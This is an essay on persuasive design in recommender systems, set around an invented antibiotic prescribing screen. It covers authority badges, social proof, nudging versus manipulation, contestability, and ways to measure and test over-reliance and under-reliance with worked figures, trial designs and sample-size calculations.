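# Persuasive interface design in recommender systems: authority cues, social proof and the contestability of suggestions

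## How recommendations persuade, and what it means to contest one

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks options for a user, from films to medical treatments, and presents them as suggestions. Ricci and Werthner (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, describe such systems as help for people who lack the personal experience to choose one item from an overwhelming set. This description fits a doctor less well than someone looking for a film, because a doctor has experience and part of the job is to notice when a suggestion is wrong. Persuasive interface design means presenting a suggestion with elements that make the user more likely to take it.

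A hospital doctor prescribing an antibiotic might see a screen with the name of a drug at the top. A badge beside the name reads "recommended by specialists", and a line under that reads "87% of users accepted this". The screen then gives the reason that the drug suits patients with this test result. Two buttons at the bottom read "accept" and "reject".

The drug name is the suggestion. The badge is an authority cue, which points to an expert, an award, an institution or a credential. The 87% line is social proof, which shows what other people chose, rated or accepted. Both are persuasive cues, interface elements meant to make acceptance more likely. The reason is an explanation, which describes why the system made the suggestion or why it may suit this case. An explanation can persuade too, but it at least gives the doctor something to check. Acceptance means that the user does, chooses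 or endorses what the system suggested, even if a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because it was at the top of the screen.

### What the system computes and what the interface adds

A recommender system takes a set of options and some data about the user or the case, scores each option by how well it is likely to fit, and shows the few with the highest scores. In the oldest kind, collaborative filtering, the data are other people's opinions. Ricci and Werthner quote an early definition in which people supply recommendations and the system aggregates them and directs them to suitable recipients.

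When a system already uses other users' choices to rank items, a label such as "87% of users accepted this" next to the top item may repeat much of the same evidence. A user who treats the label as independent confirmation is counting that evidence twice.

A ranking doesn't need badges or counts, which designers choose to add, but a list without them isn't neutral either. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, point out that showing a subset of the options hides the rest, that any order favours some items over others, and that designers have no entirely neutral way to present a choice. Some influence is therefore unavoidable, but designers can decide whether it depends on the quality of the suggestion. If a badge makes right and wrong suggestions alike more persuasive, users will accept more wrong ones as well as more right ones.

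The psychologist Cialdini (2021), in *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion*, a reprint of an article from 2001, sorts the ways of winning compliance into six principles:

- Liking: people go along with those who like them and resemble them.
- Reciprocity: people return favours and treatment in kind.
- Social proof: people follow the lead of others, above all of others similar to themselves.
- Consistency: people stick to commitments that they made actively, publicly and voluntarily.
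- Authority: people defer to experts.
- Scarcity: people value a thing more as it becomes harder to get.

Liking, reciprocity, consistency and scarcity are awkward to attach to a list of antibiotics. Liking needs a character for the user to like, reciprocity needs a favour, consistency needs an earlier commitment by the same user, and scarcity needs a shortage or a false claim of one. Authority and social proof each need only one line of text, which fits any item. The system probably already logs the acceptance count needed for social proof.

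There are also good reasons to follow both cues. Cialdini argues that a well-chosen expert offers an efficient shortcut to a good decision, and that some medical or legal questions require so much specialized knowledge that people have to rely on experts. A doctor can reasonably heed specialists, but the worry is that the doctor will stop evaluating the recommendation once the badge is there.

### Two routes to acceptance

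*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguishes two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, people work through the arguments and ask whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule to something easy to notice, such as who is speaking. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) gives "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness" as examples of such rules. The badge seems to appeal to the first rule and the 87% line to the second.

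Richard Petty and John Cacioppo drew nearly the same distinction, but called the two sides a central route, through the arguments, and a peripheral route, through cues. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports a test of the distinction on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a taped proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some heard strong arguments, with statistics and data, and others heard weak ones, such as the story of a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious post. Half believed that the tape drew on a report by a class at a local high school, and half on one by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education. Half also thought that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and the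 other half that it was ten years away.

The Carnegie name made weak arguments more persuasive than the high-school name did, but only among listeners with little reason to listen closely. In standardized attitude scores, where higher means more favourable, weak arguments scored 0.25 under the Carnegie name and −0.64 under the high-school name when the exam was ten years away. When the exam was a year away, the same arguments scored −0.38 and −0.58, a difference that was not statistically significant. Strong arguments scored 0.64 and 0.61 in that condition, so the source made almost no difference to them either.

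The study covered one campus and one topic, did not involve a recommender system, and asked students for opinions they did not have to act on. Someone might also find the result reassuring for medicine, reasoning that doctors care about their patients and so, like the students facing the exam next year, should hardly be influenced by the badge.

I don't think the theory supports that much comfort, because motivation is only half of it.

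Chaiken and Ledgerwood hold that people process information carefully only when they want to and have the attention, knowledge and time to do it. A doctor near the end of a shift may want to think carefully but have very little time. In their model, people also have a level of confidence they want to reach (the sufficiency threshold), and they make an effort only while their actual confidence falls short of it. If so, a badge and a high acceptance count could do harm by making the doctor feel sure enough before reading the reason. This is an inference from the theory, and it needs testing on professionals.

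Even people who care about the answer and read on may not be fully protected from the influence of a source's credibility. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) found that credibility alone determined people's attitudes when the task seemed unimportant. According to the paper's title, such shortcuts can also bias careful thinking.

Chaiken noted in 1980 that people who rely too much on shortcuts will accept some conclusions they would have rightly rejected after scrutiny, and reject some they would have rightly accepted. For recommender systems, the corresponding errors are over-reliance (accepting a wrong suggestion) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one). A user who judges suggestions by their badges can make both errors, accepting a bad suggestion that has a badge and rejecting a good one that lacks it.

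Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) note that both models posit two qualitatively different modes of persuasion, and argue instead for a single one. The dispute matters little to a designer. An endorsement can count as evidence on either view, and the practical problem is how much weight it gets compared with the facts of the case.

### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term, is a feature of the environment in which people choose that steers them without forcing the choice and is meant to leave them better off. Putting the safest adequate antibiotic first would be a nudge. In *Explainable Persuasion in Interactive Design*, Cemiloglu, Catania and Ali describe persuasive systems slightly differently, as software designed to reinforce, change or shape attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. Jesse and Jannach find the two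 ideas hard to separate in practice and treat them as overlapping, which seems sensible. The badge on the antibiotic screen could count as either.

A workable test for separating manipulation from other influence is whether the influence depends on the user believing something false or failing to notice what is going on. Jesse and Jannach mention airline websites that use nudging techniques to sell non-essential extras. This can count as manipulation, and it fails Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge because it doesn't serve the customer. They raise a milder doubt about the "Amazon's Choice" label, since it is not always clear that the highlighted product is the best one for the buyer.

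The badge "recommended by specialists" is honest persuasion if a panel of infection specialists reviewed the drug for this kind of patient. If the panel endorsed the drug in general and never considered patients like this one, the badge is true but misleading. If the manufacturer paid for the badge and the screen doesn't disclose it, the badge is manipulation. Cialdini makes a similar distinction. At a hospital where stroke patients were neglecting their home exercises, he had the therapists' diplomas put on the wall, and he reports that compliance rose 34%. He defends this by arguing that the expertise was real and the patients hadn't known about it.

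Cemiloglu and colleagues would go further and have the interface disclose its persuasive techniques so that users can consent to them. For example, an online slot machine would explain that its auto-spin function makes play easier, may interfere with impulse control and can be turned off. They concede that designers may dislike the idea because disclosure can make a technique less effective. That is a commercial cost, but the objection is weaker in a hospital, because a cue that stops influencing doctors once they understand it probably gave them little useful information.

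### The recommender as an adviser

The wish to make software persuasive is older than online shopping. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) note that Buchanan and Shortliffe listed acceptance and persuasion among the goals of explanation in expert systems, programs built to reproduce a specialist's reasoning. In the early 2000s, B. J. Fogg's work on persuasive technology gave researchers a general framework for software that changes what people think and do. According to Jesse and Jannach, the common definition of persuasive technology, which goes back to Fogg, rules out coercion and deception.

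Gretzel and Fesenmaier (2006), in *Persuasion in Recommender Systems*, applied the idea to recommenders by studying the questions a system asks to learn a user's preferences. They found that the relevance, transparency, length and effort of this process acted as cues to its value. These cues affected how much users enjoyed the process and how well they thought the recommendation fitted them. Because this outcome is perceived fit, a well-made questionnaire can convince a user that a mediocre suggestion suits them well.

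In *Creating More Credible and Persuasive Recommender Systems*, Yoo and Gretzel (2011) treated seeking and giving advice as a social process. They viewed the recommender as an adviser, so designers could draw ideas from research on what makes human advisers influential. They acknowledged that many social cues known from other settings had not yet been tested in recommender systems.

In *Persuasive Recommender Systems*, Yoo, Gretzel and Zanker (2013) cite a 2009 survey in which 59% of internet users were unhappy with the product recommendations they got from online shops, and conclude that researchers should study what makes people likely to accept recommendations. But some of those unhappy users may have received bad recommendations, and a more credible adviser would only have made them more likely to buy the wrong thing.

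### What an explanation is for

In *Explaining Recommendations*, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff identify seven benefits that an explanation may bring. These give us terms for describing what is missing. The definitions in the table below largely follow *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), and the right-hand column adds an invented line for the antibiotic screen.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Example |
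|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "Ranked by lab results and allergies" |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "Allergy record out of date? Correct it" |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | "Our pharmacists review this tool monthly" |
| Effectiveness | Help users decide well | "Suits this infection; avoid in kidney failure" |
| Persuasiveness | Change what users believe or do | "The specialists' choice" |
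| Efficiency | Help users decide quickly | "Main difference from drug B: one dose a day" |
| Satisfaction | Leave users feeling that they benefited | "Here is the short version, in plain words" |

*Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) warns that the aims of an explanation can be incompatible, and that evaluators therefore have to state which aim they are testing.

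Persuasiveness and effectiveness differ most clearly. The warning about kidney failure will lead users to reject some suggestions they would otherwise have accepted, often rightly. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) also notes that the two goals may conflict. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) states more bluntly that persuasiveness generally serves the provider, and that an explanation can score well on it without honestly reflecting how the model works.

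*Concentrating on the Impact* (2023) measured this conflict by comparing the rating users gave an item after reading an explanation with the rating they gave after reading the full description. If the first is higher, the explanation oversold the item. Ratings were on average 0.2 points too high after explanations that the paper labels "motivating" and 0.1 too low after those labelled "avoiding". These differences are small, but they show that wording can push a user's estimate in either direction.

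Scrutability conflicts with persuasiveness for a different reason. An invitation to correct the allergy record implies that the system may be using bad data, and it appears right beside a badge of specialist endorsement. A designer with an acceptance target therefore has a strong incentive to hide the invitation in a menu. Scrutability can also reduce effectiveness, because corrections take time and a user who mistakenly changes an accurate entry will get worse suggestions afterwards.

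### Contesting a suggestion

A system is contestable if people can challenge an output, with reasons, and get a response that can change it. Scrutability, a related property, includes being able to tell the system that it is wrong. Contestability also requires a person or system to respond.

A reject button falls well short of this. The doctor might reject the antibiotic because the patient reacted badly to a related drug years ago at another hospital. The button records the refusal but not the reason, so nobody can check whether the allergy record is incomplete or the ranking rule overlooks related drugs, and the next doctor to open the file may see the same suggestion under the same badge. The 87% line implies that 13% of users did not accept, but the screen omits whatever those users knew.

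If the screen were contestable, the doctor could state the objection and send it to a pharmacist or to a process with the power to act on it. The answer might be a corrected record, a different suggestion, or an explanation of why the original one stands. The objection may fail, but it must be possible for it to change the record or the suggestion.

The reject button is also available only to the doctor. The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and may be the only one who remembers the earlier reaction. A contestable system therefore also needs a way for a patient who never sees the screen, or someone acting for them, to raise the objection.

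## Setting the goal and the test: accepted suggestions or good decisions

A team that adds a badge to a screen that suggests antibiotics has to decide how to measure success. The acceptance rate is easy to measure because the software already records every click on "accept", but it includes wrong suggestions as well as right ones, so it rises whether the badge helps doctors or misleads them. The team could enlarge the badge, move the reject button into a menu and report a success within a week without checking whether patients got the right drug.

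*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI-assisted home search, keeps acceptance as a measure but pairs it with later ratings of how well the home suited the buyer. It treats high acceptance followed by low satisfaction as the sign of over-reliance. This works tolerably well for houses, because a buyer who tours a bad match soon knows it, but less well in medicine, where a doctor may never find out that another antibiotic would have worked better.

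### Promotion and satisfaction

Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney named the two goals in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005). An explanation serves promotion if it convinces people to take an item, and satisfaction if it helps them judge accurately how good the item is for them. Satisfaction in this sense has little to do with feeling pleased and is close to what Tintarev and Masthoff call effectiveness.

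In their experiment with a book recommender, participants rated a recommended book from an explanation alone, with the title and author hidden. They then read about the book and rated it again, so a higher first rating was a sign of overselling, as in *Concentrating on the Impact*. One explanation was a chart of ratings from readers with similar tastes. Another listed words from the book's description that matched the participant's tastes, and a third listed the participant's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. The chart led people to overrate the books, while the other two explanations produced estimates that were much closer on average. An earlier comparison of 21 explanations for films had found a chart of this kind to be the most persuasive, so a designer who went by persuasiveness would have picked the explanation that misled people most.

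The second rating in that study was still an expectation, because nobody read the books. In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) had people try the items. They showed 237 users the names and pictures of unfamiliar musical artists, each with a line about who had liked the artist on Facebook, and asked how likely the users were to check the artist out, from 0 to 10. At least three days later, 175 of them came back, listened to songs by some of these artists without seeing the line, and rated how much they liked them. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.17, so the first accounted for about 3% of the variation in the second.

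The experiment can't show whether the social line caused this, because every version had one. No group saw only a name and a picture, and people may predict their own taste just as badly from those alone. The result does show that a system tuned to raise the first rating would get almost no information about the second.

Professionals can accurately predict their own satisfaction with a decision and still make the wrong one, as when a doctor is happy with the wrong antibiotic. The standard therefore has to come from a source outside the user, such as a laboratory culture or a panel of specialists who reviewed the case. The goal is then appropriate reliance, which means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

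The choice of goal can determine whether a design looks like a success or a failure. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had university students write a short data analysis proposal and gave each of them eight AI suggestions for revising it, four of them deliberately flawed. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why. The students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, while the others accepted 65% and 81%. Overall acceptance was therefore lower among students who gave reasons, at 64% compared with 73%. A team with an acceptance target would have judged the requirement a failure, although it led students to accept fewer flawed suggestions and more sound ones.

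### When acceptance is a reasonable goal

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, reports that researchers used to try to maximise how far people followed advice, and that this focus changed as imperfect AI advisers became more common. Maximising acceptance makes sense when the system is much better than its users and they can't tell when it is wrong.

Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs. The system picks the right one in 95% of cases, the doctor alone does so in 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 32% of cases, and the system will be right in 89% of those. A doctor who always accepted the system's suggestion would therefore be right 95% of the time instead of 70%. In this hospital, a cue that persuades hesitant doctors to accept suggestions helps patients. A designer who considers only wrong acceptances will miss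 the harm done when doctors reject correct suggestions.

The case for deferring to the system weakens quickly as the doctor's accuracy approaches the system's. If the system is right in 80% of cases and the doctor in 75%, the system is right in only 57% of their disagreements, and a doctor who knows one relevant thing that the system doesn't, such as an old allergic reaction, will often be right to overrule it. Even a system that is right 95% of the time overall may be right far less often for patients with kidney failure, and a badge that persuades doctors to trust the system in general will persuade them in those cases too.

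Getting doctors to accept suggestions is a defensible goal only for kinds of cases where someone has measured the system's advantage and keeps measuring it. Even then, persuading the doctor is an odd way to use that advantage. If the system's suggestion should be followed in nearly every disagreement, the doctor's signature is no longer much of a safeguard, and the hospital would do better to admit this and put its checks elsewhere.

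Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that users of a highly accurate system can get good results by complying with everything. Their accuracy then reflects the system's quality and doesn't show whether they can spot an error. Even so, 16 of the 22 studies the paper reviewed reported the accuracy of final decisions.

### The measures

In the table of main measures, "right" and "wrong" refer to the suggestion, judged against an outside standard. Z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard normal curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1.

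| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown |
| Over-reliance | wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions shown |
| Under-reliance | right suggestions rejected ÷ right suggestions shown |
| Switch fraction | switches to the suggestion ÷ first judgements that differed from it |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to a right suggestion ÷ cases with a wrong first judgement and a right suggestion |
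| Relative self-reliance | right first judgements kept ÷ cases with a right first judgement and a wrong suggestion |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) |
| Sensitivity d′ | Z(share of right suggestions accepted) − Z(share of wrong suggestions accepted) |
| Criterion c | −½ × [Z(share of right accepted) + Z(share of wrong accepted)] |

Measuring acceptance requires only a log of users' responses to suggestions. Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance also requires knowing whether each suggestion was correct. The switch fraction and the two relative measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas, require a record of the user's judgement before the suggestion appeared. These measures are worth the extra work because acceptance alone doesn't distinguish agreement from influence. For example, a doctor who had already chosen the suggested drug would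 accept the suggestion without relying on it.

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves a numerical judgement towards the advice. If a doctor first thinks of 400 mg, the system suggests 600 mg and the doctor settles on 500 mg, the weight is (500 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first judgement. Someone also has to check the advice before judging whether a weight of 0.5 is good or bad.

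Researchers define over-reliance in different ways. In the table, it means accepting any wrong suggestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the user's first judgement was right and they then switched to wrong advice. Under this narrower definition, a doctor who had already chosen the wrong drug before the system suggested it has not over-relied. The narrow count is better for isolating the system's influence, while the broad one is better for counting patients who got a wrong drug that the system suggested. Figures from studies that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

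Signal detection theory uses two measures, sensitivity and criterion, to separate two reasons for accepting more suggestions. Sensitivity is how well users tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and is zero when they can't tell at all. The criterion is how much convincing they need before they accept, and is negative when they lean towards accepting. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used the same formulas and found that the criterion can differ between interfaces whose users are equally accurate. Their values are not comparable with values for accepting suggestions, because their "hit" is noticing that a theme is present in a word puzzle.

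### A cue that raises accuracy and still does harm

The invented figures below show how much these measures can differ. The system makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 800 are right. Without a cue, users accept 75% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones. With the cue, those rates rise to 85% and 60%, respectively. Rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as a correct outcome, which is generous because the user still has to find a better option.

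| | No cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 800) | 600 | 680 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 200) | 60 | 120 |
| Acceptance rate | 66% | 80% |
| Correct outcomes | 740 | 760 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Criterion c | −0.08 | −0.64 |
| Cost, if a wrong acceptance costs 3 and a missed right suggestion costs 1 | 380 | 480 |

With this cue, acceptance rises by 14 points and there are 20 more correct outcomes, which would probably delight a product team. But over-reliance doubles, from 60 cases to 120. If giving a patient the wrong drug is three times as bad as passing over the right one, total harm rises by about a quarter.

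The cue prevents 80 missed right suggestions but adds 60 wrong acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than one and a third times as harmful as a miss. That threshold is well below a ratio of three. In medicine the ratio will often be above the threshold, though it depends on the drug.

Whether the cue helps also depends on the system's accuracy. With the same acceptance percentages, the cue raises the number of correct outcomes only if more than 75% of suggestions are right. With the three-to-one weighting, it does more good than harm only if more than 90% are right. A cue that helped when the team tested it can therefore become harmful if the system gets somewhat less accurate, even if doctors respond to the badge exactly as before.

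A user who accepted all 1,000 suggestions without reading them would get 800 correct outcomes, more than either group, but would also have a higher cost than either, at 600.

The badge changed both signal detection measures. The criterion fell, so users needed less convincing to accept a suggestion. If that had been the only change, a rise to 85% acceptance of right suggestions would have brought acceptance of wrong ones to about 44%, or 87 cases. The other 33 of the 120 wrong suggestions accepted come from the drop in sensitivity, which means users had become worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. We would expect this if the badge led some of them to stop reading the reason, but we can't establish the cause from these numbers alone.

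Making these users readier to accept suggestions would also have helped very little. In the standard model, which assumes normal curves of equal spread, the best possible shift of the criterion alone would have lowered the cost from 380 to about 376. To improve such users' decisions, a designer has to raise their sensitivity by giving them something to check.

### Building the test

A good first step is to vary the badge independently of whether the suggestion is right, so that right and wrong suggestions each appear with and without it. If only right suggestions carried the badge, the team couldn't tell whether doctors accepted them because of the badge or because they were right, and wouldn't learn how the badge affects doctors' response to wrong ones.

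This arrangement isolates the cue's effect, but it deliberately understates how useful an informative badge would be. If a panel endorses right suggestions more often than wrong ones, the badge carries information, and users who follow it in practice will do better than they did in the test. The team can run a second comparison in which the badge appears on the suggestions that would carry it in the finished product. During a long test session, people may also notice that the badge means nothing and begin to ignore it, which would make the cue look weaker than it is.

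Researchers have to plant the wrong suggestions, because a decent system makes too few errors on its own to measure over-reliance. Tao and colleagues chose theirs to represent common failures of language models: an invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, a faulty inference and a structure unsuited to the genre. For the antibiotic screen, comparable errors might be a drug the patient is allergic to, a dose too high for failing kidneys, and a drug the local bacteria resist. The doctor must be able to catch each error from the record, since otherwise even perfect attention wouldn't help. The test should use written cases, never live patients, and participants should learn afterwards which suggestions were wrong.

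Deciding how many flawed suggestions to plant is harder. In the student experiment, half of the suggestions were flawed. Doctors who saw that many errors in a session might become far more suspicious than they are at work, where most suggestions are right. A realistic share keeps their suspicion at its usual level but gives each doctor few wrong suggestions to judge.

The test also needs an arm without the cue, which the music study lacked. An arm with no suggestion is useful too, because it shows whether the user and the system together do better than the user alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers make this comparison instead of measuring over-reliance and under-reliance. It is better to do both, because in the worked example the screen with the cue would have passed this comparison more easily than the plain screen.

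In some arms, participants should record their own judgement before they see the suggestion. This is the only direct way to see who changed their mind, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this sequence. But a doctor who has just committed to a drug may be harder to sway than one who sees the suggestion first, so a test that always asks for a first judgement may underestimate the cue's effect on a screen that doesn't ask for one. Including both kinds of arm lets the team measure how much difference asking makes.

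Where no first judgement exists, the team can estimate how many people switched by comparing them with the group that saw no suggestion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this case by case. If 60% of doctors choose drug A for a given patient without help, and 80% choose it when the system suggests it, then the suggestion had room to change the decisions of 40%. The rise of 20 points is half of that, so the estimated acceptance under disagreement is 50%. The method sets the figure to zero when people move away from the advice, which hides any backlash. It also produces only group estimates, so it can't identify which doctors switched.

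The participants should be the people who will use the system. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and many set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such studies are cheap and can show that a cue can influence people. But they are poor evidence of how an infection specialist would respond, who knows more than a crowd worker, has more at stake and may have seen 50 suggestions that week.

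### Repeated use and the choice of estimand

A doctor who sees the badge for the first time may look into what it means. After 200 cases, the doctor may accept a suggestion as soon as they see the badge, or may no longer notice the badge at all. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, argue that trials of decision aids usually ignore such changes. All 274 randomised trials in their review included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 took explicit steps to deal with these changes. An AI tool screened the papers and a single human reviewer corrected its output, so the exact count may be off, but a fair number of mistakes would not change the pattern.

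They define four quantities that a trial might estimate, called estimands. Theirs compare having an algorithm's help with not having it. The definitions carry over to a cue if every group sees the suggestion and only the cue differs. For the case that a user handles at time t:

- The global effect compares users who have had the cue on every case up to t with users who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares users who meet the cue for the first time at t with users who have never had it.
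- The habituation effect compares users who have had the cue all along with users who meet it for the first time at t.
- The skilling effect compares users who had the cue until t and then lost it with users who never had it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. Suppose doctors who have never seen the badge accept 30% of wrong suggestions, doctors seeing it for the first time accept 40%, and doctors who have seen it for months accept 60%. The immediate effect on over-reliance is 10 points, habituation adds 20, and the global effect is 30. A one-afternoon study would measure little more than the first 10 points. If doctors who lose the badge after months then accept 36%, the skilling effect is 6 points, and removing the badge doesn't immediately restore their old vigilance.

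A hospital that plans to keep the badge permanently should choose the global effect late in the trial as its main estimand, with over-reliance as the outcome. The habituation effect is the natural second choice because it shows whether a short test of the next badge would be misleading. Skilling matters most if doctors also work in places without the system.

The design has to match. Some trials toss a coin for every case, so that each doctor sees the cue on about half of them. This is convenient, but the doctors then get only half of the exposure and form only part of the habit. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for a simple model in which users agree with the system more and more as they get used to it, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial, the estimated effect on correct decisions is too low by

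(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

where p is the share of cases with assistance, μ is the share of right suggestions, and β is the extra probability of agreement that full exposure eventually brings. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the shortfall is 6 percentage points. For over-reliance alone, the same model implies a shortfall of (1 − p) × β, or 10 points.

The model also implies that growing automation bias raises the share of correct decisions as long as the system beats chance, because people who agree more often with a mostly right system are right more often. A trial that reported only accuracy would record the increased bias as an improvement. This is a strong reason to report results for right and wrong suggestions separately throughout.

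Wang and Baiocchi propose the stepped double wedge, in which some users always have the assistance, some never do, some start at staggered times and some lose it at staggered times. This design allows all four effects to be estimated without bias, but it needs many people. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than the coin-toss trial only with at least 175 users when the habit was strong (β = 0.2), and at least 833 when it was half as strong. The median trial in their review had 89. For small groups they suggest a plain trial in which each person always or never gets the assistance, and most hospitals will have to settle for that. Where doctors discuss the system with each other, the trial may have to assign whole wards instead of individuals, which requires even more people.

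### How many people the test needs

Take a test meant to detect a rise in over-reliance from 30% to 40%, with the usual 5% two-sided significance level and an 80% chance of finding the rise if it exists. If all judgements were independent, each arm would need

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 354

judgements. But judgements by one doctor resemble each other, since some doctors are trusting and others aren't. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation within a person is ρ, the number has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the arm needs about 1,027 judgements, or 52 people. A comparison of cue and no cue needs two such arms, so 104 people.

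These must all be judgements of wrong suggestions, because accepting a right one isn't over-reliance. If 20% of the suggestions are wrong, a doctor has to work through 100 cases to produce 20 usable judgements. Cutting the session to 20 cases leaves four wrong suggestions per person, which lowers the factor to 1.3 but raises the number of people needed in the arm to 116. Adding cases per person reduces the number of people needed only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, each arm needs at least 36 people, however many cases each person judges.

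The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot study should replace it with a measured value. If the correlation were 0.2, the test would need 85 people per arm with the same 20 judgements per person. A team that can't recruit on this scale can still run a smaller test, but it should not treat a non-significant difference as evidence that the cue is safe.

### What logs can and cannot show after release

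Once the system is in use, its logs cover far more cases than any trial. The team can see how acceptance changes over months, how it differs between wards, how long doctors look at a suggestion before accepting it, and how often they change the dose. If the team withholds the badge from a random group of doctors, it can also measure how much the badge raises acceptance in real work.

Logs do not show whether the extra acceptances were good ones. In the worked example, acceptances rose from 660 to 800 because users accepted 80 more right suggestions and 60 more wrong ones. The log would look the same if they had accepted 140 more right suggestions and no more wrong ones, but correct outcomes would have risen to 880 instead of 760.

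A click also doesn't show how the person made the decision. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, the interface made accepting a suggestion the easiest option, and some participants took suggestions merely because they didn't contradict what they had planned to say. Edits may not be a reliable sign of care either. In *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of students who used AI for their assignments, those who adapted its suggestions did not score significantly higher on evaluating information than those who accepted them unchanged. The comparison covered only 44 students, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, some of those who accepted suggestions unchanged had thought about them and could give their reasons.

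Logs are much more useful with what Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment, in which the system records the suggestion it would have made for doctors who don't see it. The team can then compare how often doctors choose the suggested drug with and without the suggestion on the screen.

The other is an audit, in which specialists who can't see the suggestion or the badge decide what the right drug was for a random sample of cases. The sample has to include rejected suggestions as well as accepted ones. If the auditors in the worked example looked only at accepted suggestions, they would find that 9% were wrong without the cue and 15% with it, which might not alarm anyone. With rejected suggestions included, the team could work out the total number of wrong suggestions, and would see that the share of these that users accepted had gone from 30% to 60%.

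## Using authority cues

When a badge on an antibiotic prescribing screen reads "recommended by specialists", a doctor can't tell what the specialists did. They may have spent a week reviewing this drug for this infection, or the software company may employ two specialists who have never reviewed the drug. Authority cues look much alike on a screen, so it helps to sort them by what supports them.

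| Example | What stands behind it | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Dr Okafor reviewed this drug for kidney infections" | A named expert's review of this item | Whether the review fits this patient |
| "Best new medicine of the year" | An award | What the judges compared, and on what criteria |
| "Designed by certified physicians" | A credential | Whether the physicians examined this suggestion |
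| A university hospital's logo | An institution's brand | Whether anyone there checks the output |
| "Human expert" or "AI" | A kind of adviser | How good this adviser is |
| "Right in 91 of 100 audited cases" | The system's own track record | Whether those cases resemble this one |

Credibility is earned when it rests on results that someone has checked, as with an audited track record. The bare words "human expert" only claim credibility, because they rest on the word of whoever wrote the screen. Awards, credentials and brands are often earned too, but usually by something other than the suggestion. For example, physicians get certificates by passing exams, and a hospital builds its reputation by treating patients. A designer who puts these next to a drug is using credibility earned elsewhere to support it, which is fair only if the physicians or the hospital helped judge that drug.

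### How much an endorsement should count

An authority cue is informative to the extent that the endorser would have withheld it from a bad suggestion. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

P(good, given the endorsement) = p × g ÷ [p × g + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is the probability that the item is good before the user sees the endorsement, g is the share of good items the expert endorses, and b is the share of poor items the expert endorses.

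Suppose a doctor thinks a suggested drug has a 50% chance of being right. An endorsement from an expert who endorses 90% of good suggestions and 60% of poor ones should raise that only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. If the expert endorses 90% of good suggestions but only 10% of poor ones, the endorsement should raise it to 90%. The results differ only because the first expert endorses poor suggestions more often. The table also includes an expert who endorses nearly everything and a starting probability of 80%.

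| Share of good and poor items endorsed | From 50%, with badge | From 50%, without | From 80%, with badge | From 80%, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 10% | 97% | 31% |
| 90% and 60% | 60% | 20% | 86% | 50% |
| 90% and 90% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

The badge would look the same in all three rows. With the generous expert in the middle row, a missing badge is far more informative than a badge, since it lowers the probability from 50% to 20%. A hospital with a generous panel would therefore do more good by marking the drugs the panel declined to endorse than those it endorsed. The screen would have to distinguish the declined drugs from drugs the panel never reviewed, for which a missing badge means very little.

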